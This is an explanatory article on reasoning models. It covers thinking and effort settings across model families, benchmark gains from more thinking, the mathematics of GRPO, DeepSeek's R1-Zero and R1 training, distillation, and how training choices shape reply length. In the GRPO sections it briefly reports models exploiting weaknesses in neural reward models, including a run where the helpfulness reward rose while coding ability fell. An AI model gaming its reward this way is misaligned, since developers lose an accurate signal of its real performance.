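The Thinking version did about as well as the version built to answer directly, but the researchers only read the probabilities of the answer labels from a single forward pass. A model that can choose between "yes" and "no" after an empty block might still write out its reasoning when writing a full answer. This reasoning leakage is a known weakness of switches that only close the block.

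When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to decide automatically whether a fast model or a thinking model should handle a request. To the user, this looks like one model that sometimes decides to think, but there are two sets of weights. The router doesn't need to write any reasoning. Lin and colleagues tested models that write no text and instead return a probability for each option in one forward pass. Deciding when to pass a request to a slower model was one of the tasks on which the best of these models most outperformed the best ordinary model.

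### Claude's change from token budgets to effort

Older Claude models had a thinking setting, budget_tokens, that took a number of tokens. Anthropic has replaced it with "adaptive" thinking, in which the model determines whether and how deeply to think, and an effort setting that applies to the whole reply. The table shows this change across the models Anthropic currently documents.

| Claude models | Token budget | Adaptive thinking | Can developers turn thinking off? |
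|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Yes | No | Yes, off by default |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Yes, but deprecated | Yes | Yes, off by default |
| Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | No | Yes | Yes, off by default |
| Mythos Preview | Yes | Yes, by default | No |
| Sonnet 5 | No | Yes, by default | Yes |
| Opus 5, Haiku 5.5 | No | Yes, by default | Only at high effort or below |
| Sonnet 5.5 | No | Yes, by default | Only the thinking before the reply, at high effort or below |
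| Opus 5.5, Fable 5 to 5.2, Mythos 5 to 5.2 | No | Yes, by default | No |

Outsiders can't see the prompt that reaches Claude, but Anthropic's advice on caching shows part of how its settings work. A caching service stores its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when the next prompt begins with the same text. Anthropic warns that changing the thinking settings or the effort level can prevent this reuse, because both are "rendered into the prompt itself". Changing the old token budget had the same effect. If these settings only controlled when the software cuts off the thinking, changing them would leave the prompt the same and the stored work usable. Claude's settings therefore reach the network at least partly as text, as they do in gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4.

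Some newer models also let the developer change the effort level mid-conversation by sending a separate system message. The stored computation for everything before that message remains valid. An instruction in the text would behave the same way, since it can affect only what comes after it.

The wording of these instructions is unknown, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's servers also force a block to close in some cases. Anthropic calls effort "soft guidance" and refers developers to max_tokens for strict control of spending.

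When a model doesn't allow thinking to be turned off, the server enforces this by returning an error before the model writes anything. Outsiders can't tell from the error whether the weights could answer without thinking. With Qwen3 or V4, anyone can test this by writing the closing marker into the reply. The test can't be run on Claude models from 4.6 onward, because developers can't place text at the start of the reply.

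A documented problem may explain the restriction. With thinking off, Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes its tool calls as plain text or includes internal tags in the visible answer. A model trained mostly with thinking on could well format its replies less reliably without it, and a company might prefer not to offer that mode. This is a guess, and cost, safety monitoring or simplicity could equally explain the decision.

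### What more thinking buys

OpenAI's effort levels allow a clean comparison, because the weights and the question stay the same and one line of the prompt changes. These are some of the results on the gpt-oss model card, without tools:

| Benchmark and model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, gpt-oss-120b | 50.4% | 80.0% | 92.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science), gpt-oss-120b | 67.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
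| MMLU (college-level exams), gpt-oss-120b | 85.9% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| HealthBench Hard (difficult health conversations), gpt-oss-20b | 9.0% | 12.9% | 10.8% |

Scores rose by over 40 points on competition mathematics and by about four on the college exams. On the health conversations, the smaller model scored slightly lower at high effort than at medium, by two points. On most tasks, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the text's length, so each doubling added about the same number of points, and the last few points took the most tokens. According to vLLM's summary, DeepSeek's technical report on V4.1 similarly found that efforts of 60 to 80 keep most of the accuracy of effort 100 with well under half the tokens.

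Qwen3 shows the effect of turning thinking off altogether. The final Qwen3-32B scored 81.4 on AIME 2024 with thinking and 31.0 without it. On Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness, the two modes were almost equal, at 93.8 and 92.8. In creative writing tasks with a required length, the model came closer to the target without thinking, scoring 87.3 against 73.5. The Qwen team used slightly different sampling settings for the two modes, but this could hardly explain the 50-point gap on AIME.

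Li, An and Du (2026), in *SANZARU*, measured the effect on teamwork. Three copies of a model had to defuse a simulated bomb. The first could see the bomb but not hear, the second held the manual but could only gesture, and the third could cut the wires but not see. Teams of Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with thinking disabled and 59.7% with uncapped thinking. In both conditions, the agents wrote some private reasoning in ordinary prose before acting in each round, so the gain came from adding a thinking block to that reasoning.

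This result also affects the comparison between models. To save money, Li and colleagues disabled thinking for three of the seven models in their ranking, and Qwen-3.8-Flash came last. A score of 59.7% would have put it third. They acknowledge that the ranking reflects each model as they ran it rather than its full ability.

Lin and colleagues examined what happens when software interrupts the thinking. For each question, the model generated one thought of at most 2,048 tokens. To test a smaller budget, they cut that same thought at an earlier point, closed the thinking block and read the probabilities of the possible answers. The budget wasn't in the model's input, so the model couldn't adjust its thinking to fit. Because the shorter thought is always the beginning of the longer one, the comparison isn't affected by chance differences between separately generated thoughts.

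Small thinking budgets sometimes lowered scores below those with thinking off. With a budget of 128 tokens, DiffusionGemma lost more than 13 points on both images and video. It is a diffusion model, so this result may not apply to models that write one token at a time. Thinking cut off that early may have restated the question or raised a doubt without settling it, and the network then has to answer with that fragment in its input. Larger budgets helped. On images, with the full 2,048-token budget, Qwen3.8-27B narrowly outscored the best model that writes no text, using about 400 tokens of thinking per question. A similar model needed about 1,200 to do the same on video.

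The probabilities usually got worse, however. Lin and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones:

Brier score = Σ (p − t)²

The sum runs over the options, and t is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A model that gives 90% to the wrong one of two options scores 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, whereas one that gives it 60% scores 0.72. Thinking raised the Brier score, meaning the probabilities became less accurate, for 10 of 13 models on images and 12 of 13 on video. This is likely because the thinking block already contains an answer when it closes, so nearly all the probability goes to that answer, whether it is right or wrong.

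The benefit was much larger in games, where each decision affects the next. In BALROG, a set of games, Qwen3.8-27B got 8.1% of the way through without thinking and 28.0% with it. It wrote an average of 1,636 thinking tokens per decision.

### What happens to earlier thinking

Developers also have to decide what to do with a thinking block after the reply is finished. OpenAI tells them to remove the reasoning of earlier turns from conversations with gpt-oss. One reason to do so is to save space. On AIME problems, gpt-oss-20b writes over 20,000 tokens of reasoning on average, and it can read about 131,000 tokens at once, so seven such problems in one conversation would exceed that limit if the reasoning stayed in.

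When a model pauses for a tool call, such as searching the web or running a program, its reply is unfinished and the plan it was following is in the thinking block. DeepSeek's script therefore keeps the thinking when tools are in use. Anthropic likewise treats a series of tool calls as part of a single turn and requires developers to send back that turn's thinking blocks.

Anthropic's API discards the thinking from completed turns for Haiku 4.5, Opus models before Opus 4.5 and Sonnet models before Sonnet 4.6. For later models, it keeps all the thinking by default. The user then pays for the old thinking again as input, but the beginning of the prompt stays the same between requests, so the service can reuse its stored work. Anthropic reports that keeping the old thinking does not harm performance.

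Old thinking can disappear even on these models. Claude Opus 5.5 can't read Claude Fable 5.1's thinking blocks, so the API drops them when a developer switches from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 mid-conversation. On the newest models, the API also checks whether the text before a thinking block has changed, and the request can fail if a developer has edited an earlier message.

After a model's earlier thinking has been deleted, the model can still read the user's messages, its own answers, and any remaining tool calls and results. Suppose it found the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 in a thinking block and answered only "21". If the user then asks how it got there, the model will probably describe the Euclidean algorithm correctly, because that is the usual method. But it is working out a new explanation from the question and the answer, and nothing in its input would show whether the deleted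 thinking used another method or contained a mistake.

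## How does group-relative policy optimisation teach a model to think before answering?

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method in which a language model writes a group of replies to the same question and a program scores them. Training then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If replies that work through the problem before answering are correct more often, the model learns to do this. GRPO's formulas treat each reply as one sequence of tokens and have no separate term for thinking.

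*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that wrote ordinary step-by-step solutions. GRPO raised the model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. About a year later, DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1-Zero and R1.

### Scoring a group of rollouts

Training starts with a question q and a frozen copy of the current model, written π_old. The copy samples G complete replies, o₁ to o_G. Each reply, called a rollout, includes both the thinking and the answer. A scoring rule or a second model gives each rollout a reward, r₁ to r_G.

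GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Aᵢ is the rollout's advantage, which is positive if the rollout scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below. Without the subtraction, training would make a rollout with a small positive reward more likely even if most of the others scored higher. The division puts all questions on the same scale, so a rule that awards 100 points for a right answer produces the same advantages as one that awards one point.

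For rewards of 1 (right) and 0 (wrong), the formula simplifies. If a fraction p of the group is right, each right rollout has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). In a group of 16, this gives:

| Right rollouts | Advantage of each right one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

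A rare success on a hard question therefore has a much larger effect than a routine success on an easy one. But the model has to succeed at least once in the group. If it solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts has only about a 15% chance of including a right answer.

### Changing the weights

Training next adjusts the model's weights, θ. Leaving aside two safeguards, it moves them in this direction:

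(1/G) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ Aᵢ ∇ log π_θ(oᵢₜ | q, earlier tokens)

Here oᵢₜ is token t of rollout i, nᵢ is the number of tokens in the rollout, and π_θ(…) is the probability the current model gives that token. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises the token's log probability fastest. This change is multiplied by the advantage, so the token becomes more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

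Supervised fine-tuning uses the same ∇ term, but on text the model did not write and with 1 in place of Aᵢ. GRPO is therefore close to imitation, except that the model imitates its own better replies and becomes less likely to produce its worse ones.

One safeguard limits how much training can change a token's probability on the basis of old rollouts. It uses the ratio between the token's probability now and its probability when the rollout was written:

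ρᵢₜ = π_θ(oᵢₜ | q, earlier tokens) / π_old(oᵢₜ | q, earlier tokens)

For each token, training maximizes:

min[ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ]

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token in a good rollout originally had a probability of 10%. Raising that probability increases the objective only until it reaches 12%. If the token were in a bad rollout, lowering its probability would increase the objective only until it reached 8%.

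The limits matter only if the model is updated more than once on the same batch of rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* describes a single update per batch, so the ratio was exactly 1 and the clip had no effect. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 8,192 rollouts at a time and trained on them in 16 portions. After the first portion, the model differed slightly from the one that had generated the rollouts, so the clip could take effect.

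In the first round of reinforcement learning for R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10. Taken literally, this lets a token's probability grow to 11 times its previous value before the upper limit applies. The lower limit never applies, because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that a small ε can stop the model from learning from many tokens, while a large one can make training unstable.

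The other safeguard is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, π_ref, which is an earlier version of the model. For each token, the penalty is:

Dᵢₜ = π_ref/π_θ − log(π_ref/π_θ) − 1

Both probabilities are for the same token after the same text. The penalty is zero when they agree, 0.31 when the reference model's probability is twice as high, and 0.19 when it is half as high. On average, the penalty equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models.

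Together, these parts give the quantity that GRPO maximizes, averaged over questions:

J(θ) = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ { min[ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ] − β Dᵢₜ }

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. It was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* but only 0.001 for R1-Zero. DeepSeek also replaced R1-Zero's reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. The model could therefore move far from its starting point over a long run.

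The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* uses the probability of a whole rollout instead of each token's probability, and it does not divide by nᵢ. The paper's remarks about clipping refer to tokens, however, so the training software probably worked token by token. Dividing by nᵢ can affect how long a model's replies become.

### What GRPO replaced

GRPO modifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that many developers used to train chat models. PPO has the same clipped ratio but calculates the advantage using a second network, called a value model, which reads an unfinished reply and predicts how much reward the finished reply will earn.

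The value model is usually about as large as the model it helps to train, so it takes up a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, since the reward normally arrives only at the end of the reply. Long reasoning makes the final reward even harder to predict, because a model may write half a page based on a wrong assumption, notice the mistake and start again. GRPO does not need this prediction because it compares the rollout's reward with the average reward of other finished rollouts.

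PPO subtracts the drift penalty from the reward at every token, whereas GRPO keeps it out of the reward. PPO's penalties add up over a reply, and DeepSeek suspects that this discourages long replies.

DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO's λ setting determines how heavily the advantages depend on the value model's predictions for later positions. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, a common default, but came close with λ at 1.0, where the calculation no longer uses those predictions. This was one task and one fairly small model, tested by the company that developed GRPO, but it suggests that GRPO's main benefit is efficiency rather than better results. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) likewise describes GRPO as more efficient than PPO, with comparable performance.

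### One advantage for the whole rollout

Group-relative policy optimisation computes one advantage, Aᵢ, for each rollout and applies it to every token. In a rollout with 9,000 thinking tokens and 100 answer tokens, all 9,100 get the same advantage, as does the marker between the two parts.

GRPO can therefore improve the thinking even if the reward depends only on the answer. Let z stand for any thinking text that the model might write. The probability of a right answer is then:

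P(right | q) = Σ P(z | q) × P(right | q, z)

The sum runs over all possible thinking texts. Training can raise the total by making useful thinking more likely (the first factor) or by making the model better at turning its thinking into a correct answer (the second). A program that checks only the final number is enough to train both.

The method is crude, though, because every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a rollout contains an algebra mistake but the model corrects it and reaches the right answer, the mistake gets the same positive advantage as the correction. If another rollout contains an excellent idea but the last number is copied wrongly, training makes the idea less likely. These errors in assigning credit tend to average out over many rollouts, because mistakes are more common in failed attempts than in successful ones. But training may still reinforce harmless habits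 that happen to be common in successful attempts.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes process supervision, a finer version in which a second model scores each reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later steps. Tokens in different steps of the same rollout can therefore have different advantages, but the difference comes from the step scores, not from whether a token is part of the thinking or the answer.

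DeepSeek didn't use such a scoring model for R1-Zero because it had found that models learn to exploit weaknesses in neural scoring models during long training. Retraining the scoring models would also have required more resources and made training more complex.

### A worked example

R1-Zero had two rewards, which DeepSeek added with equal weight. The accuracy reward depended on the answer, and the format reward on whether the model had put its reasoning inside the thinking tags. Suppose that each is either 1 or 0, and that four rollouts try to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462:

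| Answer | Thinking tags | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (right) | Yes | 2 | +1.41 |
| 21 (right) | No | 1 | 0 |
| 7 (wrong) | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 3 (wrong) | No | 0 | −1.41 |

The average reward is 1. The standard deviation is √((1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4), or about 0.71, and 1 divided by 0.71 is 1.41. (Some software divides by 3 instead of 4 under the root, which gives 1.22. The published formulas specify only "std".)

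Training now makes every token of the top rollout more likely, including the opening tag, the steps of the calculation, the closing tag and the answer. It makes the bottom rollout less likely. The two in the middle have advantages of zero, which make them neither more nor less likely. One is right and the other wrong, but a right answer without tags earns the same reward as a wrong answer with them.

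After more training, all four rollouts may have the tags. If only one is right, the rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 1. The average is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages are +1.73 for the right rollout and −0.58 for each of the others. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 would give the same advantages, because adding one point to every reward raises the average by one point and leaves the spread unchanged. The format reward therefore affects the advantages only if some rollouts in a group leave out the tags.

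When all four rewards are equal, subtracting the average from each gives zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. Only the drift penalty still acts on the weights. Rewards are equal when a question is too easy or too hard, and the computation used for those rollouts is largely wasted.

Early in training, however, a model can learn to write a thinking block even from questions on which thinking did not help. If all four answers to a question are wrong and only one rollout has the tags, that rollout gets a reward of 1, the others get 0, and its advantage is +1.73.

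### The R1-Zero run

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base and placed every question in a short template. The template names the tags and describes an assistant that "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind". It doesn't specify any particular kind of reasoning, such as checking results or trying a second method.

R1-Zero's earliest thinking blocks were thus a response to a prompt, like the step-by-step answers that Kojima and colleagues obtained by adding one sentence to theirs. The prompt probably mattered for training too, because without it a base model would hardly ever use these particular tags, and the format reward would have had almost nothing to reinforce.

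The questions had answers that a program could check. For mathematics, the program compared the model's final answer with a reference answer and scored it 1 or 0. For programming, it ran the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 512 in total. The run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem, and reached 86.7% with a majority vote among several attempts. The gains were largest on hard problems. On MATH, accuracy at the three easiest of five levels soon reached 90% to 95%, while accuracy at the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the run.

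R1-Zero's replies also grew steadily longer, reaching hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem. Neither reward depended on length. The simplest explanation is that rollouts with more reasoning were right more often, so training favored them, although a bias in GRPO's formula may have contributed.

Until step 8,200, DeepSeek stopped each rollout at 32,768 tokens. It then doubled the limit to 65,536, and accuracy and response length both jumped. A rollout that hits the limit while still thinking has no answer to score, so the old limit would have penalized long reasoning that might have reached a correct answer. That could explain the jump, but DeepSeek describes only one run, so we can't compare it with one that kept the old limit.

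DeepSeek highlighted an intermediate version of the model that stopped partway through a derivation, wrote "Wait, wait" and started again. The company called this an "aha moment", though other researchers dispute how much of such behavior comes from reinforcement learning.

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning started from a base model that had already been trained on a great deal of worked reasoning, some of it probably written by other language models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's training data included many mathematical texts and programs, and that some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The company says it didn't include these answers deliberately.

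The reinforcement learning also took little compute compared with the training before it. R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU hours, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. Wang and Kantarcioglu give 2.788 million hours on the same type of chip for the initial training of DeepSeek-V3, so the reinforcement learning added less than 4%.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read. The model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, and its answer section contained only the final result. It was also weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 from the same base model in four stages.

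The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, which DeepSeek calls cold-start data. To make them, DeepSeek sampled several R1-Zero replies to each problem and kept those with right answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more examples in the same way, and people checked the rewrites. DeepSeek-V3 also expanded R1-Zero's bare results into full solutions for the answer section.

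The examples affected how the thinking sounds. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek chose this style because users find it more engaging, but cautions that R1's vivid reasoning mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and doesn't show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

In the second stage, DeepSeek applied GRPO again, with an added reward for keeping the thinking in one language.

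In the third stage, called rejection sampling, the model from the second stage wrote several replies to each of a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. It also discarded replies whose thinking mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. In these, the replies to some simple requests, such as "hello", contained no thinking. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on all of the examples.

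In the fourth stage, GRPO used both checkable questions and general requests. Two neural reward models scored the responses to the general requests. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the thinking as well. Because GRPO applies one advantage to the whole rollout, a helpful answer still made the thinking before it more likely. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training could raise the model's scores without making it better. In one such run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

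DeepSeek tested R1-Zero and the model after each stage of R1's training:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After cold start | After first GRPO round | After second fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

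The cold-start examples alone raised the base model's AIME score to 59.0, and GRPO added 15 points. The final R1 is far better than R1-Zero at following instructions and handling general requests, but it scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8 against 88.1). Making the replies readable and versatile may have weakened raw problem-solving, though the two models differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

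The second fine-tuning restarted from the base model, so it discarded the weights that GRPO had produced in the second stage and kept only text that the earlier model had written. The newly fine-tuned model still scored 78.1 on AIME, slightly more than the 74.0 of the model whose reasoning it had imitated.

### Learning to think by imitation

Training one model on another model's output is called distillation. DeepSeek used its collection of about 800,000 examples to distill R1's way of working into six smaller models. They had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters and came from two other families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. For each example, this training maximizes:

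Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | q, earlier tokens)

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the example reply, including its thinking, closing marker and answer. The student model generates no rollouts, and there are no rewards or advantages. It learns to predict the next token of existing text, as a base model does, and that text includes a thinking block.

DeepSeek reports that the distilled models reasoned better than the ordinary chat versions of the same models. The distilled models differ from R1 in size and layer design, so they could not have received R1's weights or any special component from it. Training on text alone was enough for them to start writing thinking blocks.

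This kind of distillation requires thinking that the student's developers can read. A company that publishes its model's full reasoning gives competitors training material, which helps explain why OpenAI cited competitive advantage when it hid o1's reasoning. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) explores a way around hidden reasoning. Its method prompts a teacher model to write a brief solution and then expand it. The student learns from this visible text, without access to the teacher's weights, probabilities or hidden reasoning. The teachers were two large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2.

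### GRPO in 2026

DeepSeek still used GRPO for V4, with settings close to those of its earlier models. Each specialist model went through supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. For V3.2, DeepSeek had followed this with a round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that on-policy distillation, in which a student model learned from the specialists, entirely replaced that round. The student is the model that users run, so it learned much of its thinking from specialists trained with GRPO.

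On-policy distillation also removes the crudeness of a single advantage per rollout. In earlier versions of the method, each token had its own advantage:

Aₜ = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 40% and the student gives it 10%, the advantage is +1.39. If the teacher gives it 1% instead, the advantage is −2.30. A mistake early in the thinking can therefore get a negative advantage even if the final answer is right. DeepSeek found this version noisy and often unstable, so for V4 it compared the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary.

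DeepSeek also changed how it scores tasks without a checkable answer. It used the model being trained to judge rollouts against a written rubric, instead of training a separate model to produce a single number. Reinforcement learning then improved the model's judging along with its replies.

Researchers outside DeepSeek also use GRPO, often in modified form. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) calls the method popular and uses a variant named DAPO, which keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong rollout. This avoids updating the model on groups whose rewards are all equal. The study also dropped the drift penalty and the format reward, on the grounds that both can limit exploration.

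*What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) includes a GRPO run with 8 rollouts per question and no drift penalty. The run started from DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had already learned to write thinking blocks by imitation. These later versions of GRPO change or remove several parts of the original formula, but they still compare each rollout with others for the same question.

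These examples don't show how common GRPO is across the industry. DeepSeek publishes its training methods in unusual detail, while OpenAI and Anthropic disclose much less about how they train their reasoning models.

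## Which training choices decide the length and style of the thinking?

Four training choices most affect the length and style of the thinking: how the training formula weights the tokens of a long reply, whether the reward penalizes length, which examples the model imitates, and which parts of a reply each reward covers. Developers don't always intend the result. For example, R1-Zero's replies grew steadily longer during training, even though none of its rewards depended on length.

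### How averaging over tokens favors long mistakes

The GRPO formula in the DeepSeekMath paper divides each sampled reply's contribution by its number of tokens. Suppose two wrong replies to the same question have 100 and 1,000 tokens, and both have an advantage of −1. Each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the short reply and −0.001 in the long one, so the formula penalizes each token of the long reply a tenth as much.

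This can lengthen replies. Suppose the two replies begin in much the same way, but the short one ends at token 100 and the long one continues. Training lowers the probability of ending with a weight of −0.01 and the probability of continuing with a weight of only −0.001, so the model is more likely to continue the next time it reaches such a point. Without dividing by length, both choices would get the same weight.

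The effect is reversed for correct replies, because a short reply gets more encouragement per token than a long one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and argued that it may partly explain why R1-Zero's replies grew longer. How much it explains is unclear, because the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* omits the division and DeepSeek's training software may have omitted it too.

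Liu and colleagues also object to dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because this gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. Suppose the model gets one question right once in 16 attempts and another right eight times. The total size of the 16 advantages for the harder question is about half that for the other question with the division, and about a quarter without it.

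Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. The advantage is the rollout's reward minus the group's average. The software divides each reply's summed loss by the same constant, such as the maximum permitted length, so a token counts equally in a long reply and a short one.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" compared GRPO with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Replies grew longer under both methods as the rewards rose. With GRPO they kept growing even when the rewards had nearly stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. Dr. GRPO also made wrong replies much shorter on test problems, with similar accuracy. So part of the growth seems to come from reasoning that helps, and part from GRPO's formula. We can't infer the proportions for R1-Zero from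 this experiment, because R1-Zero is hundreds of times larger.

Other groups had seen replies lengthen with PPO, an older method whose original formula doesn't divide by length. Division by length could have contributed there as well as in GRPO, because Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO programs they examined included it anyway. They suspect that programmers carried this over from the first stage of training, where software packs text into pieces of equal length and the division makes no difference.

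### What DAPO and GSPO change

*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a different correction. It adds up the contributions of all tokens in a group of rollouts and divides by the group's total token count. If the group contains 4,000 tokens, each token in the wrong replies of 100 and 1,000 tokens gets the same weight, −1/4,000. The ByteDance team made this change partly because very long replies often contained gibberish and repetition, which the original formula hardly penalized. It also wanted the model to learn more from good long replies.

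DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28. With a limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the objective stops rewarding the increase, while a token at 90% can rise all the way to 100%. The 0.2 limit therefore holds back unlikely tokens, and the team found that replies to the same question became nearly identical. These tokens could include words that a model rarely writes at first, such as "wait".

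The team started from the base model Qwen2.5-32B and added its changes one after another:

| Training method | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring replies that hit the length limit | 36% |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + only groups with both right and wrong replies | 50% |

Weighting all tokens equally added only one point, although the team reports that it made training more stable and the growth in length healthier. The size of each gain may depend on the order of the changes. DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model and twice as many training steps.

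Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) addresses a different problem with long replies. GRPO compares each token's current probability with its old one. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that these ratios are noisy and that the noise accumulates over a long reply until training can collapse. Since the reward belongs to the whole reply, they use one ratio for the whole reply too:

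sᵢ = (π_θ(oᵢ | q) / π_old(oᵢ | q))^(1/nᵢ)

The exponent turns the ratio into an average change per token. In the main experiment, the clip limited increases to 0.04% per token, which lets the probability of a complete reply rise by about 49% at 1,000 tokens and by a factor of about 55 at 10,000 tokens. Without the exponent, replies of different lengths would need different limits.

GSPO particularly helps mixture-of-experts models. After a single update to a 48-layer Qwen3 model, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same reply were different, which made the token ratios jump. Alibaba's Qwen team had previously dealt with this by recording the experts and forcing the updated model to use them again. GSPO made this unnecessary, and the team used it to train later Qwen3 models.

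GSPO keeps the bias that Liu and colleagues described. The gradient that Zheng and colleagues derive still divides each token's advantage by nᵢ, the length of the reply, so GSPO penalizes a wrong reply of 1,000 tokens less per token than a wrong reply of 100.

### Length penalties and example replies

A developer can also control length directly through the reward. The crudest penalty is a cap on reply length, because the software usually scores a reply cut off by the cap as a failure. The ByteDance team found that this interfered with the model's training, and that excluding those replies from the training update raised accuracy by six points.

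The team then added a gradual penalty for long replies. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1. There was no penalty up to 16,384 tokens. The penalty then rose linearly to 1 point at the limit of 20,480 tokens. A correct reply of 18,432 tokens, halfway through this range, therefore scored 0.5.

Suppose a group contains a right reply of 10,000 tokens, a right reply of 18,432 tokens and two short wrong ones. The rewards are 1, 0.5, −1 and −1, and the advantages are +1.26, +0.70, −0.98 and −0.98. Training makes both right replies more likely, but it favors the shorter one almost twice as strongly. A right reply at the length limit earns 0, which is still more than a short wrong reply gets, so giving up a right answer for a shorter wrong one never earns a higher reward under this penalty, though it could under a harsher one. DeepSeek also used length penalties to train the effort levels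 of V4, released in 2026.

Imitation affects length too. The average length of the roughly 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for R1's second fine-tuning varied greatly by subject:

| Subject | Examples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General requests | 177,812 | 1,420 |

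A model that imitates these replies learns to write at length about programming and briefly about everyday requests, with no reward for either. DeepSeek also included very short thinking. To get concise replies to sums such as 1 + 1, it showed DeepSeek-V3 an example with only three sentences of thinking about 5 + 4.

### The dispute over the "aha moment"

R1-Zero's replies got longer and contained more passages in which the model questioned its own work. DeepSeek tracked ten words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found that their count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek takes this as evidence that the model developed new reasoning strategies by itself, and presents the "aha moment" as the clearest example.

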